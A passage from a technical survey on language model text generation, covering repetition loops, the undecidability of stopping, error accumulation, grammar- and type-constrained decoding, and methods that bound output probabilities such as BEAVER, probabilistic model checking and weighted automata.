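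One explanation for these loops is that a model can learn to restate a fact more easily than to find the next step. Suppose 70% of the steps in the training texts make progress and 30% go back, but the model can't distinguish the correct next step from four others. It then gives each of the five a probability of 14%. Going back, at 30%, is the most probable action, so greedy decoding picks it every time. A higher temperature lets the model escape the loop but doesn't teach it the correct step, so its answers remain longer than necessary.

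In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The table compares the share of answers that loop on these tasks and on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | AIME 2025 | Tasks that cause loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 62.0% |
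| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 30.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 0% | 4.7% |

The two closed models date from 2025, and these rates may not apply to their successors. Qwen3.5-27B, a later open model, repeated itself until its context window was full in 8.5% to 10% of samples on a computer-aided design task in *ExpConCAD* (2026), while GPT-5 never did.

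Some runaway texts contain no loop. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that writes single bytes instead of tokens. Under greedy decoding, 42% of its answers on one test reached the limit of 32,768 bytes. Half of these were loops, and in the other half the model kept reworking the problem in new words. None of its training examples showed how to end such a long text. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a model for which one stage of training excluded the end token from the training loss, so the model got no practice in predicting it.

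The simplest protection is a counter outside the network. After a fixed number of reasoning tokens, the software ends the reasoning and makes the model start its answer. Limiting the answer's length as well guarantees termination, and the proof requires no knowledge of the network. Twist and colleagues found that forcing this transition can also improve accuracy for models that often reach the token limit. But it can't provide a solution the model hasn't found. With three versions of such a safeguard, the byte model still solved only 120 of 198 problems, compared with 170 for the token-based model it was made from.

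### Why stopping is undecidable without a length limit

A transformer can carry out any computation, one token at a time, if it can generate unlimited text. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) that a transformer that reads its own earlier outputs can simulate any Turing machine. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that a transformer can simulate about t steps of a Turing machine by generating t intermediate tokens before it answers.

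In such a simulation, each output records the machine's new state after one step, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol under the head, the network adds up the moves to get the head's position, then uses attention to look up the last symbol written there. The text serves as the memory, so the network doesn't have to store the tape in the digits of a number, as it does in the undecidability proof for iterated networks.

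This difference affects the precision the network needs. Pérez and colleagues assume exact arithmetic with fractions of any size. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length, because the network has to distinguish positions. For a million tokens, the logarithm is about 20. Both proofs use idealised attention, and both require more precision as the text grows.

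If the model produces the end token exactly when the simulated machine halts, no algorithm can decide for every model and prompt whether greedy decoding stops. This is consistent with the theorem that transformers are tight, because that theorem is about full sampling. A sampler that sometimes picks improbable tokens will eventually pick the end token, even if the simulated machine would have run forever.

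As with iterated networks, this worst-case result doesn't rule out a proof for one trained model and one prompt. With fixed precision and a fixed window, the question is decidable again, but answering it requires either an infeasible search over 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ windows or a shortcut such as finding a locked loop.

### How errors grow with length

A text that ends can still be wrong, and a small chance of error at every step accumulates just as a small chance of ending does. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) bounds the probability that a text of L tokens stays within a permitted distance of a correct one. If each step has at least an ε chance of exceeding this distance, the probability of staying within it is at most e^(−εL). With ε = 0.001, this is at most 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000.

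The result depends on three strong assumptions: later tokens can never undo an error, errors add up, and the chance of a new error never falls below ε. A reasoning model that corrects a wrong sum violates the first assumption. The third fails wherever the next token is practically certain, such as a closing bracket in a program.

Majumdar also argues that errors do less damage in code, where most dependencies are local, than in poetry, where one word can affect the whole text. For code, the theorem shows only that the extra loss from earlier errors is at most exponential in the length. By the paper's definitions, this is true of every kind of text, so the theorem doesn't establish that errors do less damage in code.

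*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simpler model in which earlier errors make new ones more likely. If the first step fails with probability q, and each earlier step adds c times its own failure probability, then step t fails with probability

q·(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹.

With q = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the formula gives 0.3% at step 100 and 14% at step 500. The value grows by a factor of 1 + c per step, which is the same form of growth as that of errors in reachability analysis. The paper presents the formula as a qualitative approximation and doesn't fit q or c to data.

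Experiments support part of this picture. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports tests in which researchers changed the correctness of the text a model had already written. Inserting errors lowered the accuracy of what followed by more than correcting errors raised it. Length had a separate effect that levelled off early. Long answers therefore seem to go wrong mainly because of earlier errors, and much less because of length alone.

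This suggests checking the text while the model writes it. Majumdar proves that a perfect checker, which replaces a faulty prefix with a correct one, can only reduce the extra errors that earlier mistakes cause. The proof assumes such a checker exists. For code, a program can check syntax and types as the text grows, but whether a line of a poem fits may depend on lines the model hasn't written yet.

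## Properties of generated text that can be checked at every token

A program can check some properties of a text after every token, for example whether the brackets in a formula match. The sampler can enforce an invariant for such a property, so nobody has to find one in the model's weights. In grammar-constrained decoding, the software works out which tokens would make a valid text impossible and sets their probability to zero before the sampler picks one. This technique, called masking, works like the shield around a controller, and both guarantees hold for a network of any size.

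### An invariant for matching brackets

The invariant is the set of all prefixes that have a valid completion. The empty prefix is in the set, and the mask blocks every token that leads out of the set. The mask allows the end token only if the text is valid. The sampler can't run out of choices, because every prefix in the set has a valid completion whose next token the mask allows.

Consider texts made of the tokens "(" and ")", with a limit on the number of tokens. It isn't enough to require that no bracket closes before it opens. The prefix "((((" meets this condition, but if only two tokens are left, two brackets will stay open. Let d be the number of open brackets and r the number of tokens left, not counting the end token. A valid completion exists exactly when d ≤ r, so this is the invariant. It determines the mask:

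- "(" raises d by 1 and lowers r by 1, so the mask allows it only if d + 2 ≤ r.
- ")" lowers both by 1, so the mask allows it whenever d is at least 1.
- The end token requires d = 0.

Suppose the limit is six tokens and the model always gives "(" the highest probability. After "(((", the number of open parentheses d and the number of remaining tokens r are both 3. Another "(" would require r to be at least 5, so the mask allows only ")" for the last three tokens. Many tools enforce the grammar but not the length limit, so they would allow "((((" and return an unfinished text.

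### When tokens and grammar symbols don't align

A model's tokens often don't match the grammar's symbols. One token can contain several symbols, such as "))", and one symbol, such as a long number, can take several tokens. The vocabulary can also change the invariant. If "))" is a token as well as ")", two tokens can close four brackets, so "((((" with two tokens left has a valid completion. The condition becomes d ≤ 2r, where d is the number of open brackets and r is the number of tokens left.

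The simplest way to compute the mask is to feed the characters of each token to a parser and block the token if the parser rejects any of them. Repeating this at every step is slow when the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. Tools save time by arranging the vocabulary as a tree, so that the parser processes the first characters shared by several tokens only once.

Tools that check generated text against a grammar can do much of the checking in advance. XGrammar, which Dong, Ruan and others published in 2024, separates tokens whose validity depends only on the current position in the grammar from those whose validity depends on everything still open. For brackets without a length limit, "()" is always valid, but "))" is valid only if at least two brackets are open. XGrammar checks the first kind once, before generation starts, and only the second kind at every step. Dong and others report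 speedups of up to 100 times over earlier tools.

### Enforcing types in program code

A grammar can't detect that a program uses a variable of the wrong type. Mündler, He and others extended masking to types in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025). Suppose the variable "name" holds text, and the program so far ends with "let n: number = name". Ending the line here would be a type error, but adding ".length" would give a number. To decide whether the prefix has a valid completion, the tool must search for a chain of operations that leads from text to a number.

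Types can be nested without limit, so such a search may have to stop early. The mask then sometimes blocks a token that could have led to a valid program, but it never allows an error. Mündler and others report that the method more than halved compilation errors in TypeScript and raised the share of programs that worked correctly, although a program with correct types can still do the wrong thing.

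### What masking does to the answers

Masking can make generation faster, because the software doesn't need to run the model when only one token is allowed. Geng, Cooper and others measured this in 2025 with *JSONSchemaBench*, a collection of about 10,000 real schemas, which describe the fields a data file must contain. They found that masking could make generation 50% faster and improve results on other tasks by up to 4%. The best tool supported twice as many schemas as the worst, so the guarantee depends on whether a tool implements every rule in the schema.

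Other researchers have found that format rules can harm reasoning. If the grammar allows only the final answer, the model can't write out intermediate steps. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and others, also 2025) therefore lets the model reason in free text and applies the mask only to the formulas. On two sets of symbolic reasoning problems, its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of the methods it was compared with.

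A more basic objection is that masking distorts the model's probabilities. Suppose a question requires a whole number, and the model behaves as follows without a mask:

- It starts with "3" in 90% of cases, but then ends the answer only 1% of the time and otherwise continues with ".5".
- It starts with "7" in 10% of cases and then ends the answer 90% of the time.

The mask allows "3" because it is a valid whole number, then blocks the decimal point. The masked model therefore outputs 3 in 90% of cases, although without the mask it would nearly always continue the "3" to 3.5. The unmasked model outputs the whole number 3 with probability 0.009 and 7 with probability 0.09, so 7 makes up 91% of its valid outputs.

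Rejection sampling restores these proportions by generating text without the mask and discarding every invalid result, but this takes about ten attempts per answer in the example. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and others, 2024) proposes a faster method. It records how much probability the mask removed after each prefix and chooses the prefixes that lost probability less often in later samples.

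In a 2025 paper on sequential Monte Carlo, Loula, LeBrun and others instead generate many texts in parallel and weight each by the probability that the mask left at every step. In the example, each text starting with "3" gets a weight of 0.01 and each starting with "7" a weight of 0.9. If 90 of 100 texts start with "3" and 10 with "7", the total weights are 0.9 and 9, so 7 again receives 91%. The correction is less reliable with few texts. With ten, for example, there is a 35% chance that none starts with "7". Loula and others report that small open models using this method outperformed models more than eight times as large.

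### Bounds for a model without a mask

In the example, the unmasked model gives a valid answer with probability 0.099. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute guaranteed bounds on such a probability for a real model and a given prompt. The tool explores the possible answers as a tree. Each forward pass (one run of the network) gives the probabilities of all tokens that could follow one prefix, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the token probabilities along its path.

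At any time, the total probability of 1 is split among finished texts that satisfy the property, prefixes that violate it, and texts the tool has not explored. Suppose these have probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The probability that a generated text satisfies the property is therefore between 0.6, if all the unexplored texts violate it, and 0.9, if none do. Further exploration can only narrow this interval.

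The calculation subtracts the probability of a violating prefix as soon as the violation appears. This is correct only if the property stays violated whatever tokens follow. A ban on the delete command "rm" meets this condition, because no later token can remove the command. A requirement that the text be a full date does not, since "2024-10" violates it but "2024-10-15" satisfies it. Discarding the prefix "2024-10" would remove valid texts and could make the upper bound too low. The calculation should instead check whether the prefix can still become a date, which is the invariant used for masking.

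The original version required properties that, once violated, stay violated. In a revised version, Suresh and colleagues accept any property that a program can decide for finished texts, and use early violations only to save work. Their example is a small model that writes commands for listing files and must not delete anything or change permissions. Checking only finished texts takes eight forward passes and gives an interval from 0.58 to 0.91. If the tool discards the forbidden commands immediately, five passes are enough and the upper bound falls to 0.83.

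The tool always expands the most probable unfinished prefix and stops when no unexplored text or prefix has a probability above a tolerance ε. Fewer than 1/ε prefixes of any one length can have a probability above ε, since their probabilities add up to at most 1. For ε = 0.001 and a limit of 32 tokens, the tool needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes. Suresh and colleagues prove that no method that expands one prefix at a time can reach the same tolerance in fewer passes. But the tolerance applies to each unexplored prefix separately, so thousands of improbable prefixes can together leave a wide interval.

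### Measured bounds and their cost

In the first experiments, four models wrote formulas for 100 word problems, with a budget of 100 forward passes per problem. A solver checked whether each finished formula equalled the reference for all values. The table shows the average bounds on the probability of a correct formula. The comparison method draws random texts and adds up their probabilities, counting each different text once.

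| Model | Random texts | BEAVER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 to 0.433 | 0.343 to 0.356 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.356 to 0.704 | 0.395 to 0.439 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.384 to 0.541 | 0.404 to 0.426 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.430 to 0.552 | 0.435 to 0.454 |

BEAVER's intervals are six to eight times narrower. Suresh and colleagues rank the models by their lower bounds, but the intervals support only part of this ranking. The intervals are enough to prove that the 4-billion-parameter model is the weakest and that Llama is better than Qwen3-30B-A3B. The interval for Qwen2.5-14B overlaps those of both larger models, so its rank relative to them is undetermined.

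The revised version tests three properties on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 300 prompts per property, all written to provoke violations. A prompt counts as risky if the upper bound on the probability that an answer satisfies the property is below 0.9, which proves that the model violates the property in more than 10% of its answers to that prompt. It counts as safe if the lower bound is above 0.9, and as undecided otherwise.

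| Violation | Token limit | Forward passes per prompt | Time per prompt | Risky prompts, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing a listed email address | 16 | 19 | 3.5 s | 145 to 162 |
| Writing insecure C or C++ code | 32 | 1,139 | 133 s | 97 to 155 |
| Writing toxic text | 32 | 538 | 123 s | 54 to 281 |

The passes and times are averages over the five models, with 32 prompts running at once. Email addresses take little computation to verify because a few of them account for most of the probability, whereas code and ordinary sentences can continue in many more ways. For code and sentences, the tool skips improbable tokens to save time and memory. It adds their probability, about 0.02 per prompt, to the upper bound, so the interval remains correct.

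Each bound applies to a single prompt, so Suresh and colleagues use ordinary statistics to generalize to other prompts. On the code task, 155 of 300 prompts were risky for Llama, so with 95% confidence, between 46% and 57% of all prompts from the same source are risky for it.

A smaller tolerance narrows the intervals, but slowly. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B:

| Tolerance | Code: passes | Code: interval width | Toxicity: passes | Toxicity: interval width |
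|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.39 | 82 | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.25 | 561 | 0.22 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.15 | 4,068 | 0.18 |

The random-text method in the first table is a weak baseline because it must also give bounds that hold with certainty, and it gains nothing from drawing the same text twice. A better comparison is a statistical estimate using Hoeffding's inequality, as for the hidden states of recurrent agents. An interval of width 0.25 with 95% confidence requires about 120 samples. At 32 tokens each, that is up to 3,800 forward passes, while BEAVER used 1,161 on the code task and its interval is certain.

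BEAVER's advantage over the statistical estimate shrinks as the interval narrows. To reduce the width from 0.39 to 0.15, the statistical estimate needs about seven times as many samples, while BEAVER needed 28 times as many passes.

BEAVER also does not work for long texts. If every token of an answer has a probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole prefix falls below 0.001 after 688 tokens, so even the most probable answer stays unresolved. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, so Suresh and colleagues sampled reasoning texts and bounded only the answer that follows each one.

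With one such model, 164 reasoning texts contained draft code that passed the security check, but 80 of them led to an answer that was provably risky. In the cases inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line. On the toxicity task, 301 of the same model's reasoning texts contained a decision to refuse, yet the tool could certify only one of the resulting answers as safe. A refusal can be phrased in many ways, and each wording was too improbable for the tool to explore.

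### Model checking of the most probable tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes an earlier method that represents text generation as a Markov chain, a transition system with a probability for each transition. At each step, up to a chosen length L, the method keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, but never more than k tokens. The probability of all other tokens goes to an end state that represents every text the method doesn't follow.

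A program assigns a number to each text, such as a count of male and female terms. A model checker, a tool for verifying transition systems, then computes the probability of reaching a text with a given number. The user writes the question in PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities.

The result is exact for the reduced chain but may describe only a small part of the model's behaviour. The language model Gemma needed three tokens on average to reach the 90% probability threshold. If each step keeps three tokens and exactly 90% of the probability, ten steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 full-length texts, which together hold only 35% of the probability. A computed probability of zero for biased text would then mean only that the true probability is at most 65%. Gross and colleagues don't rescale the remaining probabilities, so the missing share is known.

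In September 2026, the same researchers turned this share into an explicit bound in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026). Their method keeps every token with a probability of at least 0.5%, drops paths whose total probability falls below 0.01%, and stops after 20 tokens. The lower bound counts the finished texts that satisfy the property, and the upper bound adds everything the method dropped or cut off. Prefixes that violate the grammar count in neither bound, because no continuation can make them valid.

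The first model takes six features of a part and writes a manufacturing plan as a sequence of operations, drawn from a 53-token vocabulary. A valid plan must shape the part before refining it and finish the surface last. One version, trained on 15% of the possible parts, produced the correct plan for every test part under greedy decoding. Yet on average the kept paths accounted for only 90.7% of its probability. The other 9.3% is in improbable continuations, which greedy decoding never picks but full sampling sometimes does.

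Spieker and colleagues also report the share of parts for which they can prove a correct order with probability at least 0.9:

| Training data | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of parts | 0% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 57.6% | 70.5% | 97.1% | 100% | 100% |

From 10% onwards, none of the kept plans had a wrong order. The rise from 25% to 100% therefore shows that less probability was missing, and may not reflect any improvement in the plans' order.

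The second model writes chemical formulas as text, with a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Its trees were much larger, averaging 13,150 states, and took about eight minutes each to build. A chemistry program then tested whether each finished formula describes a possible molecule. For the 90 prompts with at least one valid molecule, the combined probability of finished texts averaged 0.248, and that of valid molecules averaged 0.084. About 66% of the probability of finished texts therefore belonged to chemically invalid formulas. These formulas had passed the structural check, so a mask based on that check would not have prevented them.

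For the other 110 prompts, the method found no valid molecule. This does not prove the model can't produce one, because the search had dropped much of the probability mass.

### Replacing the network with a weighted automaton

All of these trees grow with the length of the text. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and can process texts of any length, so it would avoid this growth if it represented the model accurately. Agarwal and colleagues propose representing a single-layer transformer as a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine whose transitions carry numbers. The numbers along each path that reads a text are multiplied together, and the value of the text is the sum of these products.

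The automaton is built from a table with one row for each possible beginning of a text and one column for each possible ending. Each entry is the network's output for the combined text. The number of states the automaton needs equals the table's rank, which is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be computed by addition and scaling.

For example, suppose a model writes only the letter "a" and stops with probability 1/2 at each step. A text of n letters then has probability (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹. Each row of the table is half the row before it, so the rank is 1 and one state is enough.

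Matching brackets, by contrast, give a table of unlimited rank. If the rows are "", "(", "((" and so on, and the columns are "", ")", "))" and so on, the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each additional row raises the rank by 1, so no finite weighted automaton can represent brackets of unlimited depth. An automaton for depths up to 10 needs at least 11 states.

Agarwal and colleagues limit the beginnings and endings to a length θ, which makes the table finite, and keep only the strongest patterns in it. To calculate the transitions, they also insert one token between each beginning and ending. The construction uses no texts longer than 2θ + 1 tokens, so the automaton may misjudge longer ones. It may also misjudge shorter ones because the method discards weaker patterns. With 50,000 tokens, even θ = 2 gives a table with about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, so a practical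 version would have to work from a small sample of the entries.

The printed conversion from attention to a recurrence also contains a mistake. The update rule already computes the weighted average, but the final step divides by the sum of the weights again. For two tokens with values 2 and 4 and equal weights of 1, attention gives 3, while the printed formula gives 1.5. Leaving out the last division fixes this. The mistake doesn't affect the table if one fills it with the transformer's own outputs.

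Agarwal and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether an automaton matches a model. The test needs only samples of the model's text, and it checks whether the differences between the automaton's and the model's probabilities, summed over all texts, are at most ε. If so, the probability of any property differs by at most ε/2. For example, if ε is 0.04 and a property has probability 0.97 in the automaton, its probability in the model is between 0.95 and 0.99. This conclusion holds with a chosen level of confidence, so it is weaker than BEAVER's bounds, but it could cover texts of any length.

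### Properties that no program can decide

Each of these methods relies on a program that decides whether a text is acceptable. For brackets and types, the program implements the definition itself. For insecure code, BEAVER uses a detector with 26 text patterns and 38 syntax patterns, so generated code that passes may contain a flaw that none of them describes. The privacy check looks for 3,294 known email addresses and would probably miss one if the model wrote "at" instead of the @ sign.

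The toxicity check is a neural network that gives each text a score. The bounds are certain, but they describe how often this network flags text as toxic. In an earlier set of 318 prompts, raising its threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the number of risky prompts for one model from 251 to 242. This suggests that the results are not very sensitive to the threshold, but it doesn't show that the network detects every insult or classifies irony correctly.

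Many important properties don't even have an accepted approximation. Nobody has written a program that decides whether medical advice is sound for a particular patient, or whether a summary misleads its readers. Such properties often can't be checked token by token either. "Nobody has ever walked on the Moon" is false, but adding "without a spacesuit" makes it true. A mask that blocked every false prefix would also block this true sentence. Even a perfect checker would have to wait for the end of the sentence to determine whether it is true, and might have to wait for the end of a summary to determine whether it is misleading.
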